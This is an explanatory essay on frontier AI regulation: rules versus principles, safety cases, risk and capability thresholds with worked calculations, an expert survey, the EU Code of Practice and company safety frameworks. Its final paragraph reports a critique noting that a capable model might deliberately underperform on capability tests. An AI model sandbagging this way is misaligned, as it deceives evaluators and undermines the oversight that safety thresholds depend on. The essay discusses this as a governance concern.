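Once a threshold has been used to identify a model for regulation, lawmakers still have to decide what its developer must do. Schuett and colleagues ask how specific those requirements should be. A ban on driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway is a rule because it forbids a specific action, whereas a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle because drivers have to work out what it requires. For frontier AI, a rule might require developers to test every system for dangerous capabilities before release, and a principle might require only that systems be safe and secure.

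Companies know what rules require of them, and regulators can easily check whether they comply. But rules go out of date, and a company can follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues mention the emissions scandal at Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pass laboratory tests and pollute on the road. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but they are harder to enforce, and an honest company may not know whether it has done enough.

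Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a matter of degree, which lawmakers should decide separately for each requirement. A requirement should be very specific only if people understand the risk well and know which actions reduce it. A strong need for legal certainty usually favours more detail. If companies' interests diverge from the public's, lawmakers should either write more detailed rules or supervise companies closely. Who should write the details depends mainly on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, and whether industry dominates the body that would write them.

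They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government published in 2023 and conclude that most should be principles for now. For instance, the law could require a developer to have a policy on dangerous capabilities but should not yet dictate its contents, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. Reporting is one of the exceptions, since lawmakers can already list the kinds of information they want.

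They recommend starting with broad principles, close supervision by regulators and independent experts, and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. As good practice becomes clearer, lawmakers should replace more of the principles with rules.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles, starting in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues explain that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less.

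This is also the weak point of the plan. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information. A company under commercial pressure will interpret "safe and secure" loosely, and a regulator that knows less than the company will struggle to object. Schuett and colleagues respond that judging a company's safety practices is easier than designing them, and that regulators can bring in outside experts. That is plausible, but if regulators don't learn quickly, principles could amount to little more than self-regulation. They concede that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

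California's law similarly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide most of its contents.

### Safety cases

A regulator that sets only a goal needs a way to tell whether a company has met it. Buhl and colleagues propose the safety case, which has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which all of this holds. They sketch a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and open to anyone with a free account.

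Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. It argues that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who attacked the system. The case expires if the model improves by more than a stated margin, for example through extra training that uses over 10% of the original compute. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real system. It is hard to see how capability tests could support a figure as small as one in ten million.

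The regulator sets the objective and the developer chooses how to meet it. The system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, so following a list of approved practices is not enough. One company might rely on evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and another on safeguards that stop people from using that ability. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility.

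Because of this flexibility, each review takes time and judgment, and a persuasive but inadequate case might pass. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries blame safety cases for false confidence. They also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

The idea has still spread quickly. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the International AI Safety Report draws on the paper by Buhl and colleagues to define safety cases, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticizes researchers who write safety cases to show that a system is aligned, because they rarely pay enough attention to reducing harm over the system's whole life. This criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend updating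 a safety case for as long as the system is in use, though their main example is the decision to release it.

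## The 2024 paper on risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung ask who should set risk thresholds and how much weight they should carry when a company decides whether to release a model. Buhl and colleagues used one such threshold in their hypothetical safety case, which had to show that the chance of an event causing at least 1,000 deaths was below one in ten million per year.

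In May 2024, a month before the paper came out, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each agreed to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. The commitments didn't specify what kind of threshold to use.

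### What each threshold is for

Koessler and colleagues give each of the three kinds of threshold a different role, depending on how closely it corresponds to danger and how easy it is to measure. The examples in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Example | Main weakness | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Tracks danger only loosely | Picking out models that need a closer look |
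| Capability | The model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen | Shows what could go wrong, but not how likely it is | Triggering extra safety measures |
| Risk | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people | Very hard to estimate | Helping to set capability thresholds and informing decisions |

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk of a release and comparing the estimate with the threshold. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working backwards through a model of how harm would occur to find the ability that would push the risk over the threshold.

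Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using risk thresholds indirectly for now. Companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely primarily on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is worried about biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. It estimates that someone attempts one every 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. It also estimates that 1% of attempts would succeed without its new model and 3% with it. The added risk is:

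0.02 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> successful attacks per year

That is one extra successful attack every 2,500 years. If the company has set a limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> per year on added risk, the model's added risk is four times the limit. A company that applies the limit directly would add safeguards or hold the model back.

For the indirect use, the company divides the limit by the number of attempts:

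10<sup>-4</sup> ÷ 0.02 = 0.005

A model may therefore raise attackers' chances by at most 0.5 percentage points, from 1% to 1.5%. This becomes the capability threshold.

Such a small increase is hard to detect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, would need about 7,700 people in each group. In practice the company would have to use a stand-in, such as whether novices can complete one difficult laboratory step with the model's help, and decide which score corresponds to a rise of half a percentage point.

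The estimated number of attempts matters even more, because such attacks are so rare that a tenfold error is quite possible:

| Attempts per year | Added risk per year | Result | Permitted increase in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Below the limit | 5 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 4 times the limit | 0.5 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 40 times the limit | 0.05 percentage points |

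Working backwards doesn't remove this error, because the same guess about attempts is built into the capability threshold. The main advantage is that the company makes the guess before a finished model is waiting for release, and outsiders can examine the guess.

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit is a reason to examine the model and its safeguards more closely, but a release isn't necessarily safe because its estimate falls below the limit. They add that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if the estimates become more reliable.

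### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries already use such limits directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to have a probability of no more than 10<sup>-9</sup>, or one in a billion, per flight-hour. Regulators based the figure on accident records. Airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, which gives a limit for each of 10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup>.

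British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for the annual risk that an accident at a plant kills a given member of the public. A risk above 10<sup>-4</sup> is normally unacceptable, and one below 10<sup>-6</sup> is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

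The Netherlands is especially strict about large nuclear accidents. The chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed 10<sup>-5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup> per year. The limit is 10<sup>-5</sup> for 10 deaths and 10<sup>-9</sup> for 1,000 deaths, so a hundred times as many deaths lowers the permitted probability by a factor of ten thousand.

Under the Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths, the invented company's model could raise attackers' chances by at most five millionths of a percentage point, which no test could detect. For a million deaths, the formula gives a limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> per year. These limits are useful examples of how to write a threshold, but AI companies could not show that they met them.

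Experts at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 had similar doubts. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a discussion that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute organised there, and cites Koessler and colleagues for the aviation limit. Participants warned that the risks of frontier AI are hard to estimate because it is new, changes constantly, has little accident history and can do so many things. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair argument about when to start, but it doesn't make up for the lack of accident data. The participants' warning is not an official OECD position.

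### The case for and against

Koessler and colleagues argue that the main advantage of risk thresholds is that they are more principled than capability thresholds. People care about a model's abilities largely because of the harm that could follow, so a limit on harm ties a company's decisions to what worries the public.

A risk threshold also lets a company compare different dangers in a common unit, which a list of worrying AI abilities doesn't provide. If a safeguard against cyberattacks prevents ten times as much expected harm as an equally expensive one against biological attacks, the company can see that it should fund the cyberattack safeguard first.

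A risk threshold also lets the company choose its safety measures and replace outdated ones, as long as the risk stays below the limit. Setting the limit early makes it harder for the company to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that the model's risks are acceptable. Having to compare risks with a limit also gives the company a reason to get better at estimating them.

Koessler and colleagues accept the objection that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, which is why they give capability thresholds the main role. But setting a capability threshold still requires a judgment about risk. A company that restricts a model once it can help a novice make a pathogen has assumed that the risk is acceptable below that point and too high above it.

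Setting a limit also requires deciding how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a useful technology, and people disagree deeply about that. But every release involves the same judgment, and others can at least argue with a limit that is written down. Participants at the Paris discussion added that a precise figure can hide how much of it is a value judgment, so a company should publish its reasons along with the number.

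Companies could also lower their risk estimates until a model passes. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), experts tended to agree that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay below risk thresholds. Their average score was 1.44 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Outside checks would help, as would relying on ability tests that others can repeat, but neither helps much with estimates that no one can test, such as the number of attempted attacks.

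Finally, a numerical limit can create false confidence. Managers may treat any risk below it as safe and stop looking for improvements. Using the risk estimate as only one input to decisions reduces this danger. So does an ALARP duty, which requires the company to keep reducing a risk that is already below the upper limit.

### Choices the paper leaves open

Koessler and colleagues don't propose a specific limit for AI. Anyone setting one first has to decide what it covers. It could apply to deaths, economic damage or both, and to one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each add a risk of 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, the public faces an added risk of about 10<sup>-3</sup> per year.

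The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Marginal risk is the increase over what would have happened without the new model. In the worked example, attackers would succeed 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> times a year even without it (0.02 × 0.01). The company could not meet a limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> on total risk, so it makes more sense to limit the risk the model adds.

The company still has to choose a baseline for measuring added risk. If the baseline includes all models already on the market, risk can gradually increase. Suppose ten successive models each raise attackers' chances of success by 0.4 percentage points over the one before. Each increase is below the threshold of 0.5 points, but together they raise the success rate from 1% to 5%. The added risk is then 8 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, eight times the limit. A fixed baseline, such as a world without frontier AI, prevents this, but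 a company might then have to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers can already get from a competitor.

A model that speeds up vaccine research might justify more risk than one that writes advertisements, but benefits are also difficult to weigh because the people who gain from a model are often not the people it endangers. A company could be required to stay below a fixed limit whatever safeguards cost, or it could follow the British nuclear approach and weigh that cost only when the risk falls in the middle band.

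The last choice is how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. If attempts might happen anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2 times a year, a cautious company would use the highest figure and allow an increase of only 0.05 percentage points. A company using the middle figure would allow ten times as much. The cautious choice is easier to defend when the harm is this severe and the estimate this poor, though it could block many useful models.

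### Who should set the limits

Koessler and her colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds now, but think that regulators should eventually define them because they have the most legitimacy. A company earns money from a release, while many of the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in the decision. Governments can also set the same limit for competitors, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Koessler and her colleagues urge regulators to explore risk thresholds but don't expect them to have an answer ready.

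Schuett and colleagues tested this view in the survey, which contained 98 statements. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 responded to at least some of the statements. A public consultation drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took part in the survey.

| Statement | Average, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when more safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
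| Stakeholder panels should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |

The respondents broadly supported the roles that Koessler and colleagues give the three thresholds, but were much less supportive of linking risk and capability thresholds, which is the paper's central recommendation. Private-sector respondents were the most doubtful, averaging −0.08 on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The average was zero on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against release.

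The experts also rejected a handover from companies to governments. The paper's plan is similar, but the survey described a more extreme version, in which companies had sole control at first. Most respondents would probably accept a leading role for regulators if companies, researchers and the public had a say.

The survey is useful evidence of what experts thought, but it is not an independent test of the paper. Schuett led the survey and co-wrote the paper, and the paper was part of the background to the questions. Anderljung and Heim are among the 54 respondents who agreed to be named. Koessler is not, though she may be one of the 111 who stayed anonymous. The acknowledgments thank her only for feedback and support.

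The consultation gives the clearest sign that people were reading the paper. Participants recommended 79 resources on thresholds, most often *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (11 times), followed by Heim and Koessler's paper on compute thresholds (eight).

Experts at a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured quantification somewhat more than the paper did. They concluded that quantitative risk tiers clarify how hazardous abilities relate to expected harm, and that companies should use systematic qualitative models where quantitative estimates fail.

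### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it is. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

For the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may add risk estimates to the definition. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin in case, for example, tests missed an ability or users get around a safeguard.

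The hypothetical company could comply by using its limit of 0.5 percentage points as a tier, with a margin below it. But the Code would not require it to state the 10<sup>-4</sup> figure from which it derived the tier, and it could describe the risk as "moderate" instead. The company chooses its own level of acceptable risk, although it has to justify the choice and give the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework.

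This is close to the paper's advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but it makes the underlying risk threshold optional. The Code's provisions on acceptable risk don't cite the paper. Anderljung helped draft the Code, but that alone doesn't show that the paper influenced it.

### What companies use

Companies had chosen capability thresholds before the paper appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks based on them in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found them in every company policy it had studied by August 2024 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). A year later, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), companies still typically compared test results with capability thresholds instead of estimating the actual risk.

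In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels", but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Anthropic's boundary as qualitative and expressed in terms of capabilities. Readers can see which abilities would trigger new safeguards but not how much risk Anthropic considers acceptable.

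GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's original version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has notes on the old safety levels in an appendix and a chapter on risk reports and their external review. Such reports could provide the estimates that a risk threshold needs, but they don't specify how much risk is too much.

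This omission is the main complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series. The institute does not necessarily share their views. The three writers examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None gave the amount of risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or a process for estimating the probability of known and unknown dangers.

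Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, even if the numbers are guesses. Their reasoning supports the first step of Koessler and colleagues' advice, because a company can't show that a capability threshold is in the right place unless it says what level of risk the threshold is supposed to prevent.

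Collman and colleagues' criticism is harder to reconcile with the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. A list of capability thresholds also covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. They believe that an honest estimate of the total risk would be unacceptably high. Readers who find that too pessimistic could still accept their point about tests, since a company that has set a limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> will exceed it without noticing if its tests miss the relevant ability.
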